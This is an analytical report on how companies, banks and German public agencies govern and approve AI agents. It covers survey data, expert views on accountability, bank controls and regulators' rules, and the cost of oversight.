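Organisations that use agents extensively seem to have gone further towards autonomy than the overall figures suggest. Among respondents from these organisations, 54 per cent said they were investing in AI that both decides and implements, and 52 per cent said their agents could interact with each other in internal processes without human involvement. A larger share, 79 per cent, were investing in AI that produces insights for a person to use in a decision. At least 33 per cent must have reported both kinds of investment, so these organisations apparently use several levels of autonomy at once, as HT Media does.

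### Do accountable agents need new management?

In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG also asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed.

One argument for new approaches is that managers ordinarily leave much unstated. A clerk with permission to give refunds would probably ask before refunding a $9,000 order, even if nobody had told her to. Jai Ganesh, chief product officer at the electronics company Harman, argued that companies must define which decisions an agent may make, how it may use data and the confidence level at which it escalates a case. Managers and workers settle much of this by judgement when people do the work, but somebody has to choose specific values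 for an agent, and few managers have had to do that before.

Speed and scale were another concern. Shelley McKinley, chief legal officer of the software platform GitHub, said today's workflows weren't built for either, and companies need processes for tracing, auditing and interrupting AI's decisions. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank warned that methods designed for human speed could leave errors unaddressed, and he called for automated monitoring. Franziska Weindauer, who runs the German testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab, said organisations need to keep checking a system for as long as they use it.

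Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere pointed out that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and that cause and fault are hard to prove when the system is complex and opaque. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the fault might lie with the model's developer, the team that connected it to the payment system or the manager who set its limit. McKinley therefore wanted developers and users to share responsibility from the start.

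The panellists who disagreed thought managers already know how to do this. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, said that managers routinely delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and remain accountable by setting clear boundaries, monitoring appropriately and judging outcomes. On this view, an agent is a new type of team member, and its unpredictability doesn't require a new approach to management.

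Others feared that talk of new methods would let people avoid blame. Amit Shah of the AI company Instalily.ai noted that society already governs fast, complex and opaque systems in nuclear power, aviation and algorithmic trading. He thought calls for new oversight models were often a way to avoid naming one accountable person. "True governance starts with a name, not a framework," he wrote. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF objected to the idea that software could be accountable and said responsibility belongs to the people who make and deploy it.

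The two sides are closer than they appear from the vote, partly because the statement combined two questions. The first is whether an agent can be accountable. Chow and McKinley, who wanted new approaches, agreed with Vosloo that it can't be accountable in the way a person is. The panel's real disagreement was over the second question, whether existing methods are good enough for the people who are accountable.

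Dias is right that managers can cope with unpredictable subordinates, but his argument works best when the manager can keep up with the work. Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, told Fortune (2026) that agents can produce so much work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". Naming a manager doesn't solve this problem, because a manager who would need 66 hours to check one day's refunds would be responsible for decisions she had no chance to examine.

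However, Stewart's proposed remedy gives some support to Shah. Stewart expects companies to borrow techniques developed decades ago for safety-critical industries, so the methods may be new to offices but already established elsewhere. But Shah's own examples also show that naming a responsible person isn't enough. Aviation has responsible captains and managers, and it also has licences, maintenance rules and compulsory incident reports designed for aircraft. A company running agents probably needs both a named person and controls that suit the speed of the work.

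Many companies seem not to have named anyone as responsible for what their AI does. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) describes a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries. Forty per cent of organisations let AI decide or act without human approval to some or a moderate extent, and at 23 per cent it was unclear who was responsible when an AI system caused a bad outcome. In the study by Ransbotham and colleagues, only 39 per cent of respondents at organisations that use agents extensively said AI had increased human accountability for decisions.

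### Expected autonomy and present readiness

Between April and June 2026, Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders in the United States, ranging from senior managers to chief officers, and interviewed 20 executives and specialists. Every respondent was directly involved in their organisation's work with agents, which had at least reached the pilot stage. They therefore probably knew more about agents than many of the people surveyed a year earlier, but they also had more reason to be enthusiastic.

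Sixty-one per cent of respondents expected most of their agents to be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". Only one in five said their organisation was prepared to redesign processes to run autonomously.

One of these figures is a forecast for 2030 and the other describes readiness in 2026, so some difference between them is natural. A company can also be ready to supervise an agent without being ready to redesign a whole process around it. The survey's press release, Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), gives a more relevant figure. Only 39 per cent said they were prepared in risk, security and governance, and 70 per cent of leaders named an inability to trust and govern agents as an obstacle to using them more widely.

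The results also do not show that leaders have become more ambitious since 2025, when 39 per cent of respondents to the earlier survey expected AI to work independently within three years. That survey covered many countries and included organisations with no plans for agents, whereas Deloitte asked Americans already working on agents a different question about a longer period.

Most of these leaders didn't regard autonomy as a reason to remove people. Three-quarters saw more value in people and agents working together than in automation alone, so at least 36 per cent both held this view and expected largely autonomous agents. But fewer than half of the organisations had worked out how to divide the work between people and agents, including which decisions an agent could make and when a person should intervene.

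In interviews, leaders mentioned poorly documented processes and fragmented data, which may help explain why this is difficult. The same problems held back the Indian agrochemical company. A company can't sensibly decide where an agent should stop for approval if nobody has written down the steps in the process. Supervising agents may also take far more time than companies have planned for. A vice-president of engineering at a consumer products company expected at least 30 to 40 per cent of staff time to move to observing agents.

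BCG's more recent survey found an even wider gap. *AI is changing enterprises, and already driving value* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of organisations expect to run autonomous agents, but only 5 per cent have the relevant controls. *Nowe miejsca pracy w erze AI, ale niektórzy mogą stracić zatrudnienie*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds that BCG surveyed 1,330 directors and senior leaders and that the organisations expect to run these agents by 2030. BCG lists six controls: limits on memory and data access, a human in the loop, testing and shut-off, control of interfaces, clear ownership, and security and audit.

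The low figure may partly reflect a demanding standard. If BCG counted only companies with all six controls, it would have excluded a company that had a reliable off switch, a named owner and full logs but lacked one of the other controls. BCG and Deloitte both sell help closing the gaps they report, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The shortage of controls is still probably real, because Deloitte's respondents had little to gain by admitting that their organisations weren't ready.

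## Banks: rules by type of system, staged release and named responsibility

Banks had formal procedures for checking statistical models long before they had AI agents. American supervisors set out their approach in 2011, so bank leaders already had some of the controls that many companies in the BCG and Deloitte surveys lacked. Their rules for AI still differ considerably. HSBC India bases its rules on the type of technology, the American bank Truist on the level of risk, and the Brazilian bank Bradesco on the features of each use.

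Most of the evidence consists of short remarks by executives or interviewers' summaries of what they said.

### One rule for machine learning, another for generative AI

HSBC India lets some established machine learning systems run without human review. IMA India cites fraud detection, money laundering screening and salary recognition as examples. But a person must review anything that generative AI produces, such as a letter or a summary. This rule covers the whole firm and follows HSBC's global practice.

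According to IMA India, the distinction reflects how serious a mistake could be, not what the systems can do. That can't be the whole explanation, because only the summary of an internal meeting needs a review, yet a screening system that misses a money launderer could cost the bank far more than a bad summary.

A better justification is that the bank can measure mistakes in fraud detection. Customers report payments they didn't make and complain when the bank blocks payments they did make, so the bank can estimate both kinds of error and decide whether the model is good enough to run alone. Errors in letters are harder to measure because a letter has no single correct version. This argument is weaker for money laundering, because a bank may never learn which launderers it missed.

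The reason, according to IMA India, is that generative AI can produce well-written, plausible text that is wrong, which is too great a risk for a regulated bank. If a fraud model broke and blocked half of all card payments, the bank would know within minutes. But a letter with the wrong repayment date looks just like a correct one, and the mistake might go unnoticed until the customer misses a payment.

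Even so, a single rule for generative AI ignores large differences between uses and could make the riskiest output less safe. Suppose a team has eight hours a day to review 500 outputs, of which 480 are notes of internal meetings and 20 are letters to customers in debt. If the team gives every output the same time, it has just under a minute for each letter, compared with 24 minutes if it reviewed only the letters.

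Fluent errors also make the review less reliable, because the reviewer reads the same convincing text. She would have to look up the customer's account to catch the wrong date, but she can comply with a rule requiring "human review" without checking it.

The blanket rule has practical advantages. Staff don't have to judge whether a use is risky, so they can't misjudge it. A harmless summary can also become risky later if somebody copies it into a loan file. And reading a draft e-mail before sending it usually takes little extra effort. The rule seems reasonable for drafting tools, at least until the bank has measured how often they go wrong.

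The rule is much harder to apply to agents. An agent may take forty steps to produce one result, and the rule as IMA India reports it doesn't specify whether a person must check each step or only the result. An agent could also use an established fraud model to score a card payment and a language model to decide what to do about the score. HSBC India automates card fraud checks but has people review the output of language models. If the bank applied the stricter rule, the customer would have to wait at the till while somebody read the agent's reasoning.

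### Truist divides systems by risk

Truist ran some systems with a human in the loop and others without, depending on the risk. Ransbotham and colleagues take this from Chandra Kapireddy, then the bank's head of generative AI, machine learning and analytics, who appeared on "Overcoming AI Hallucinations" (2025), an episode of the podcast *Me, Myself, and AI*. He wasn't one of the 11 executives they interviewed for their study, and he had left the post by the time they published it.

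Kapireddy also said he didn't think any customer-facing use in financial services affected a bank's decisions without a human in the loop. Taken literally, this is wrong, because bank software that declines a card payment as suspected fraud makes a decision about a customer before anyone can look at it. He probably meant generative AI, since the episode is mainly about that, and he warned that staff could rely too much on output that may be inaccurate.

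A year later, Truist's leaders were still emphasizing AI that helps people make decisions. Sanjay Sankolli, the bank's chief architect for AI and data, said in CDO Magazine's *Truist AI Leader on Why Efficiency Is the First Real Win* (2026) that augmentation was outperforming automation.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy, numbered 0 to 4. A simple division into systems with and without a human in the loop leaves out much of what banks could do with agents. At tier 2, an agent handling a loan application checks the applicant's credit and income and fills in the form, but waits for a person to approve each change to the bank's systems. At tier 3, an agent watching for suspicious trades closes low-scoring alerts by itself and records why. It escalates any alert that involves a restricted security or an unknown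 pattern.

Hsu and colleagues use card-fraud decisions as their example of tier 4, where nobody approves actions as they happen and software blocks anything outside the agent's limits. If the agent can't continue, the system must fall back to a safe state that the bank has defined and tested. At tier 3 the agent hands over to a person, and they see that handoff as the main risk. An analyst who receives one difficult alert after the agent has closed 300 easy ones may have little idea of what normal trading looked like that day.

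### Bradesco's classification tree

Bradesco assigns controls before a project starts. Its chief data officer, Rafael Cavalcanti, built a classification tree with three questions, according to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, an account of the Amazon Web Services interviews. The project team says whether the use involves personal data, whether the system works live or in batches, and whether a person has to approve its actions. The tree assigns a risk level and controls to each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

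Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle disputed card payments. It would read the complaint, look up the payment and credit the customer's account while the bank investigates. The agent needs the customer's name and spending record, so the use involves personal data. It answers customers while they wait, so it runs live. The bank decides that a person must approve any credit.

The table compares this version with two others. Help Net Security doesn't list Bradesco's risk levels or controls, so the ones below are only an illustration.

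| Version of the agent | Personal data? | Live or batch? | Must a human stay? | Risk level | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits customers who dispute a payment | Yes | Live | Yes | High | Approval before each credit, a cap in the payment system, full logs, an off switch |
| Sorts disputes overnight into queues for staff | Yes | Batch | No | Medium | Restricted access to data, a sample check each morning |
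| Counts disputes by type, with customers' details removed | No | Batch | No | Low | Entry in the bank's list of AI systems, a yearly check |

The question about timing is useful because timing affects which controls are possible. If the agent sorts disputes overnight, somebody can inspect a sample in the morning and rerun the batch before staff act on it. With a live agent, the bank has to build its checks into the conversation or accept that some mistakes will reach customers. A team that finds the controls for a live system too expensive can redesign the system to run in batches.

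The question about human involvement is less helpful because it is close to what the bank is trying to decide. A team can answer it easily when a law requires human approval. Otherwise the team needs another basis, such as how much money is at stake and whether the bank can recover it. None of the three questions covers these factors directly, so a team could give the same answers for an agent that can credit $50 and one that can credit $50,000, and both would get the same controls.

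The right rules can also depend on the country. Duncan Macdonald, a technology chief at Standard Bank, which operates in 22 countries, told the interviewers that he didn't want restrictions in two countries to hold back the other 20. A single rule for the whole group would hold them back if the bank based it on the strictest country. A decision tree could include the country as a further question, so the dispute agent might issue credits alone in some places and wait for approval in others. The bank would then have to maintain several versions of its rules and decide which applies when a customer in one country disputes a payment made in another.

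### From controlled test to phased production

A classification tree sets the controls at the start. The unnamed global bank in IMA India's study also requires each system to pass a series of gates before it goes into use.

1. The bank runs a proof of concept in a controlled environment. It assesses the risk from the model itself, resilience to cyberattack, the controls in the surrounding process and "contextualisation accuracy", which probably means whether the output fits the situation.
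2. A system that passes moves to a pilot.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the bank puts the system into production, and can do so in phases instead of all at once.

A governance committee monitors every stage and can send the system back to an earlier one at any point. The system doesn't reach production if an expert couldn't properly judge whether its output is correct.

The gates seem to stop projects. Many proofs of concept never became pilots, and many pilots never reached production. IMA India gives no numbers, though, and some of these projects may have ended because they cost too much or weren't useful.

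Staged release limits the damage from errors that the tests missed. Suppose a bank receives 20,000 card disputes a month and its agent gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Giving the agent every dispute at once would lead to 200 mistakes in the first month. Starting with 5 per cent would lead to about ten, and the bank could look into each one before giving the agent more disputes.

The bank can return to an earlier stage only if the earlier arrangement still exists. In the first month, the staff who used to handle disputes can still take the work back. A year later, if the bank has moved them to other jobs, the committee can still withdraw the agent but may have nobody to do its work. Returning to an earlier stage also doesn't reverse any credits the agent has already issued.

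Agents that have passed every gate need to be checked again if their models change every couple of months, as they do at Chevron. Hsu and colleagues propose voiding or narrowing an agent's approval after a major change to its model, tools or access rights. Capital One's head of enterprise AI, Prem Natarajan, told Ransbotham and colleagues that the bank keeps investing in fine-tuning (further training on its own data) so that its agents keep behaving as intended.

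Committees may also struggle with the number of agents. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the American bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, which has its own approval process for releases. If each of them built one agent a year, a committee would have about 80 to review every working day.

Their solution is to set limits on the platform itself. The bank would set a maximum level of autonomy for any agent on it, and the software would enforce that limit. The committee could then concentrate on the platform and on the few agents that need more freedom. However, one fault in the platform could affect every agent at once. Three of the six authors also work at MLCommons, the industry body that would build the tools for their scheme.

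### What supervisors require

Banks don't write these rules entirely as they please. Supervisors in the United States, Singapore and the United Kingdom treat agents quite differently.

| Country | Main document or regime | Status in early October 2026 | How it applies to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Guidance on model risk, known as SR 26-2 | Issued on 17 April 2026, with no enforceable standards | Excludes generative and agentic AI |
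| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management | Issued on 7 October 2026, taking effect in October 2027 and October 2028 | Covers all AI, with a consultation on further guidance for agents planned for 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Senior Managers and Certification Regime | In force for banks since March 2016 | Covers areas of a bank's business, whatever technology they use |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by three American agencies, replaces the 2011 approach. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, a bank considers a model's complexity and the number or importance of its assumptions, then how much depends on the output and what the bank uses it for. Models with more at stake get more rigorous testing and closer monitoring.

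A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". HSBC India makes a similar distinction between older and newer AI, but it applies its strictest rule to generative AI, while the American agencies have detailed guidance for older models and very little for newer ones.

The Federal Reserve expects a bank's general risk management to determine the controls for anything the guidance excludes, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that those general expectations apply to agents. Even for the older models it covers, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

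The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers therefore have to work out for themselves what good control of an agent looks like. Hsu, a former acting head of one of the three agencies, and colleagues think the exclusion has made it harder for supervisors and banks to compare agents. In July, the agencies were still planning to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

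There is a reasonable case against simply extending the old approach. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that this approach assumes a model will behave consistently between reviews. A system that keeps retraining breaks that assumption, and a supplier can break it by updating a model without the customer noticing any fault. They write mainly about investment firms, but a bank that rents its language model has the same problem with updates. If the bank validated an agent in January and the supplier changed the model in March, the January report would no longer describe the system in use.

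Singapore has taken a broader approach. In consulting on its guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed that institutions rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The proposal drew on discussions with financial institutions and a 2024 review of banks' use of AI. The final version also adds the degree of autonomy to the assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

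Under the guidelines, basic policies such as a ban on entering confidential information are enough when generative AI is used for drafting e-mails, summarising internal meetings and other tasks where poor performance is unlikely to do much harm. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stronger controls. This distinction supports the objection to HSBC India's blanket rule, although a bank may still choose to be stricter than its supervisor.

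The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that institutions should meet the first group of MAS's expectations from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* places oversight and risk management in the first group and controls over each system's life cycle in the second. A bank could therefore have a complete list of its agents, with an owner for each, a year before it has to meet the expectations on testing and human oversight.

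In March 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published an AI risk management toolkit that it had developed with 24 banks, insurers and other organisations. The toolkit covers agents as well as older AI and includes case studies of what the institutions learned, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*. Four days later, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on safeguards for generative AI, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes.

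### How personal responsibility changes delegation

The American and Singaporean documents both encourage banks to name the people responsible. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to identify who handles each key activity, from developing a model to monitoring it. In Singapore, a bank's list of AI systems should include the people accountable for them. This meets Amit Shah's demand that governance start with a name, but being named on a list doesn't by itself make a person liable to a penalty.

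The British regime goes further. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against her personally, but it must show that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime without ending this personal responsibility.

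A case from before the spread of AI agents shows how named responsibility can work. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the supplier running the platform. Regulators could similarly ask a manager whose bank rents an agent from a technology company what she did to check the supplier's assurances.

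Personal liability can make a leader more cautious than the bank's interests would justify. Suppose an agent would save a bank £400,000 a year, but has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a failure that costs £10 million. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, so on average the bank gains £300,000 a year. The manager responsible might well refuse to approve the agent, because she would see little of that gain, while a failure could bring her a fine and end her career.

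However, she is liable for a bad outcome only if she failed to take reasonable steps. She has good reason to approve the agent if she can show that the bank tested it, capped its payments, kept logs and released it in stages. Liability may change the conditions she sets more than how much she is willing to delegate. It should also make her wary of a supplier that won't let the bank test its product. In Singapore, an institution that can't reduce the risk of a supplier's AI to an acceptable level should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it.

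A manager may choose controls because they look reasonable rather than because they work. A rule that a clerk approves every credit is easy to explain to a regulator. It also gives the manager someone else to blame, even if the clerk has only ten seconds for each case. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a bank should no longer be able to claim that a person approves an agent's actions if the approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex. A manager who relied on approvals without ever looking at the logs would find it harder to argue that she had taken reasonable steps.

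These effects follow from the incentives, but the bank leaders' accounts don't confirm them. IMA India gives the consequences of fluent errors as HSBC India's reason, and Ransbotham and colleagues give the level of risk as Truist's. Neither source mentions personal liability, though an executive might not want to tell an interviewer that she kept a control to protect herself.

If liability does influence these decisions, it probably has the most effect when a bank considers removing a review. A manager who ends human approval makes a dated decision under her own name, which a regulator can examine after a failure. Keeping the approval takes staff time and slows service, but these effects are unlikely to lead to an investigation. She could reasonably keep the review for years after the results no longer justify it.

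## German public agencies: approval as a single event

The German agencies in the study by Schmitz and colleagues mostly examine a digital project when it starts or when somebody changes it, whereas banks that release an agent in stages examine it several times. The researchers conclude that the agencies' approach works poorly for agents, because much of what an overseer needs to know about an agent happens after approval.

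The six respondents came from six agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal. All had AI-related roles, but they weren't necessarily heads of their agencies. They know what it is like to seek approval, but probably know less about why their leaders set up the process that way. They had also all chosen to take a course on AI, so they may be keener to use it than most of their colleagues.

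### How approval works

In these agencies, separate units handle data protection, IT security and accessibility for people with disabilities. Some of these units can veto a project.

Suppose a city housing office wants an agent to check applications for the certificate that people on low incomes need to rent subsidised flats. The agent would read an applicant's payslips, work out the household's income and draft a decision for a caseworker. The data protection unit would ask what the agent reads and where the supplier stores it. The security unit would ask how an attacker could get in, and the accessibility unit would ask whether a blind caseworker could use the screen. Each unit would judge a description of the project against its own concerns, and none would have to ask whether the agent calculates incomes correctly unless somebody added that question.

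This is a reasonable way to approve older software that follows fixed rules, because the description that the units approved remains accurate.

### Why one approval doesn't cover an agent

Suppose the housing office receives 400 applications a month and the units approve the agent in March. At the start of June, the supplier updates the model, and the agent begins to miscalculate income in 5 per cent of applications. The office hasn't changed anything, so it has no obvious reason to consult the units again. If the caseworkers don't notice and the next review is the following March, the agent will have miscalculated 180 applicants' incomes by then. Rechecking 60 randomly chosen applications each month would have given the office about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors in June.

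A monthly check is a simple form of continuous oversight, which Schmitz and colleagues identify as one of three challenges that agents make harder. The second is combining governance and operational knowledge, since whoever does the check must know both what the agent may do and what a correct calculation looks like. The third is coordination between departments, for example if the housing agent takes data from a register that another department runs. Agencies already struggled with all three before they had agents.

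The study has stronger evidence about the approval system than about AI agents. The officials could describe the approval system from experience, but the interviews covered agents only near the end. The argument that the system will fail for agents therefore relies heavily on the researchers' review of other literature and their own reasoning. That reasoning is sound, but it isn't based on an actual failure of an agent in a German agency.

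As another safeguard, a caseworker at the housing office approves each decision. This can make up for a weak project approval if she can see the agent's mistakes. If the screen shows the payslips beside the calculation, she can catch a wrong income. But if the agent has already changed an entry in the city's register, she may approve the decision without knowing about the change.

### What project teams leave out before they ask

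The officials described their dealings with the compliance units as adversarial. The conflict comes partly from how agencies divide the work. A data protection officer may get the blame for a leak but little credit for a faster housing office, while the project team is in the opposite position. The interviews probably give mainly the project teams' side. A compliance officer might say that the teams come to her too late, with a plan they don't want to change.

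Some teams responded with what the study calls "self-censorship", reducing a project's scope before the compliance units saw it. These officials described asking for less, whereas some staff in companies bypass slow approval.

Self-censorship is hard to detect because it leaves no refusals in the records. Suppose a team has 20 ideas for using agents. It drops eight because it expects a veto, submits 12 and gets approval for 11. The recorded approval rate would be 92 per cent, although only 55 per cent of the ideas went ahead. A head of agency who looked at the records would conclude that compliance was blocking very few ideas.

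If the eight ideas were unlawful, the team saved itself and the units time. But the units might have approved some of them with conditions, such as a limit on which records the agent could open. In that case, the agency lost a useful service because the team guessed wrong about what a colleague would say.

Self-censorship could even make an agent less safe. A full log of the housing agent's actions would contain applicants' personal data, so a team might log less to avoid an argument about data protection. The project would then get approval more easily, but the office would find it harder to discover the income error in June. The study doesn't report a case like this, but a head of agency could check for it by asking teams which features they had removed before seeking approval.

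The officials also described overloaded staff who saw oversight as a further burden. *Der Staat im Wandel*, a study of the German state's capacity to carry out its policies, offers some support for this through interviews with more senior public-sector managers. They reported a considerable shortage of qualified staff in the agencies that implement the law, and regarded strict interpretation of data protection rules as an obstacle to digitalisation. The study isn't about AI agents, but it suggests that these complaints extend beyond the six officials, who all took the same course.

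### Central coordination and local oversight

Schmitz and colleagues propose that agencies coordinate oversight centrally but spread the work across the operating departments, which handle things like housing applications. The main advantage is that the people watching the agent would understand its work. A caseworker can see that the agent has counted a one-off bonus as monthly pay, a mistake that a data protection officer would probably miss.

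But according to the study, these departments lack the time and skills for the job. Moving oversight to them could just give more work to people who already resent it.

Staff may have time for checks if the agent saves enough of their time elsewhere. Rechecking 60 applications a month at ten minutes each takes ten hours. If the agent saves 15 minutes on each of 400 applications a month, it frees 100 hours, far more than the checks require. But if the city has already cut a caseworker's post because it expected this saving, nobody will have ten hours to spare. A leader who wants local oversight should set aside time for it before committing the savings to anything else.

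Skills are harder to find locally. A caseworker can recognise a wrong income but may not be able to read a log of the agent's actions or test a new version of the model. It would make sense for a central team to do this technical work for many offices while caseworkers check the results. A district with three caseworkers would need such a team more than a large city would, but would probably find it harder to pay for one.

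*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that an executive who approves an agent may really be approving a policy for a whole class of actions. She would then oversee the agent by evaluating that policy, monitoring results and examining exceptions. When people have little time to intervene, she may also need to restrict the agent's actions and make sure they are reversible before it starts. These are implications of the paper's theory, not empirical findings.

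For the housing office, such an approval might let the agent read payslips and draft decisions but not send them. It could also require the office to check a sample of the agent's work each month, and lapse whenever the supplier changes the model. The compliance units would still approve the project on a single day, but the office would have to keep checking it afterwards.

Some harm is hard to reverse even with good rules. If an agent wrongly rejects a housing application, the office can correct the decision a month later, but by then someone else may have the flat. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that off switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions.

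The federal government has since moved towards the central part of the proposal. In August 2026, it said in reply to written questions from the opposition party AfD that the digital ministry would steer federal IT, including AI, centrally, partly through a central AI platform and a requirement for the ministry's consent (Bundesregierung, *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes*, 2026).

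This doesn't yet solve the problem the officials described. If the ministry consents only once per project, the requirement adds another one-time approval to the ones agencies already have. The plan also concerns the federal administration, so it wouldn't directly cover state and municipal agencies, where three of the six officials worked.

### What the federal government expects of the reviewer

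In the same answer, the government said that users must check all AI-generated results. This resembles HSBC India's blanket rule for generative AI, and it gives the operating departments more reviewing to do. The AfD had asked how the government would prevent such checks from becoming a mere signature. The government replied only that it follows Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, which requires an assessment that depends on the system. It didn't mention how much time a reviewer should have, or whether anyone measures how often reviewers change a result.

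German law also limits which decisions an agency can automate completely. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which the government cited, legislation must permit the automation, and the decision must involve no discretion or margin of judgement. If a caseworker has discretion over a hardship case, the agency can't leave the decision entirely to an agent, however accurate the agent is.

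*Agentische KI und vollständige Verwaltungsentscheidungsprozesse in der Bundesverwaltung* (Jünger and Rupp, 2026), another set of AfD questions, reports that an earlier government reply gave further conditions for full automation, including technical feasibility, a legal basis for processing the data, the effect on fundamental rights, sufficient human oversight and IT security. The government said its priority for the time being was support with a "human in the loop". These conditions are sensible, but an official couldn't use them to decide a particular case without knowing what counts as sufficient.

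### The municipal pilots of 2026

Direct evidence about AI agents in government is still scarce. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) reviewed research on AI in government and found no studies of agentic systems. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* cites the six interviews but describes the evidence as emerging and specific to its context.

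The nearest thing to a test is the Agentic AI Hub, a programme in which the digital ministry pairs municipalities with start-ups. It began on 9 March 2026 with 18 pilots in 17 municipalities, according to the OECD's *Agentic AI Hub* (2026), and later grew to 20 pilots in 19 municipalities. The *Agentic AI Hub* page of DigitalService, the federal software company that helps run the programme, describes agents that review requests, analyse documents and prepare proposals for decisions. The ministry told reporters that a person should always make the final decision, according to the March 2026 news article *Maschinen sollen Papierkram erledigen*.

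*Agentic AI Hub-Pilotprojekt des Bundes*, an article from the specialist publisher Haufe, reports that processing times for complex applications fell by more than 90 per cent. It also reports that 95 per cent of the participating administrations rated the pilots positively (18 out of 19, if all of them answered), and that the administrations considered about half of the solutions directly transferable to other municipalities.

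These figures measure speed and satisfaction, not how many proposals were wrong or how often caseworkers corrected them. The organisers also chose the municipalities from almost 200 applicants, so the participants were probably more enthusiastic and better prepared than most municipalities. The ministry (BMDS) has published its own report on the pilots, *Deutschland kann KI*, but has an obvious interest in the programme's success.

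The pilots show that German municipalities can start using such systems within months when the federal government helps. This counts against reading the interviews to mean that compliance units block nearly everything. But the pilots were too short to test Schmitz and colleagues' main argument, which is about what happens long after approval. In a three-month trial with the start-up and the ministry paying close attention, somebody would probably notice the housing agent's income error. The risk of missing it is greater in the second year, when the start-up is busy with other customers.

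Many of the pilots also involved little risk. Seven of the municipalities used software that turns spoken descriptions of an office's procedures into process diagrams, and Bielefeld tested the transcription of meetings. An error in a process diagram wouldn't deny anyone a flat. The results can't show whether the choice of such tasks reflected sensible caution or the kind of self-censorship that the officials described.

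The organisers seem to have expected approval to be difficult. DigitalService asked municipalities in a questionnaire whether they had an established process for data protection clearance, had some experience with it, or needed templates and advice. Haufe reports that the second phase, from 7 September to 30 November 2026, will include designing an assistant that checks data protection by algorithm. Such a tool could shorten the wait for approval and make teams less likely to scale back their plans in advance. It would help with continuous oversight only if agencies ran it again after each change to an agent, including changes by the supplier.

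The second phase is also meant to move the hub from pilots to regular operation, which will require money for oversight as well as software. Jünger and Rupp cite a government figure of €212,849 for the direct costs of the 20 pilots, or about €10,600 each. That may be enough for a short trial, but it would pay for very little checking over the years an agent might remain in use.

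## Interviews with 154 executives: when approval takes longer than the work

Some of the German officials asked for less than they wanted because they expected a veto. Some teams stopped asking at all in companies that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, studied for its report *Reimagine 2026*. Over nine months, AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries, in confidential sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Help Net Security reports that a number of these organisations still put work that takes days through reviews meant for six-month IT programmes.

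Confidentiality probably made the executives more candid. But at least 102 of the 128 organisations supplied only one executive, so AWS mostly heard one side of each approval process.

AWS earns more if companies approve agents faster. It rents out the computing power that agents run on and sells its own agents, including a recruiter that conducts voice interviews with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Amazon also invested $50 billion in OpenAI in early 2026, and AWS's deal to offer OpenAI's models includes a revenue share, Fortune (2026) reports.

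AWS also sells the kind of control that its report recommends. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* describes products that AWS announced at its 2026 re:Invent conference for identifying, limiting and monitoring agents. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the audience that customers who can't trust agents will use them only for "small, constrained tasks", according to TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’*.

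### A month's wait for two weeks' work

In the study's example, a two-week experiment waits a month for approval. The whole process takes about six weeks, and the team spends two-thirds of that time waiting. The same month would add only a sixth to a six-month programme. As projects get shorter, a review that takes as long as before can therefore become the slowest part.

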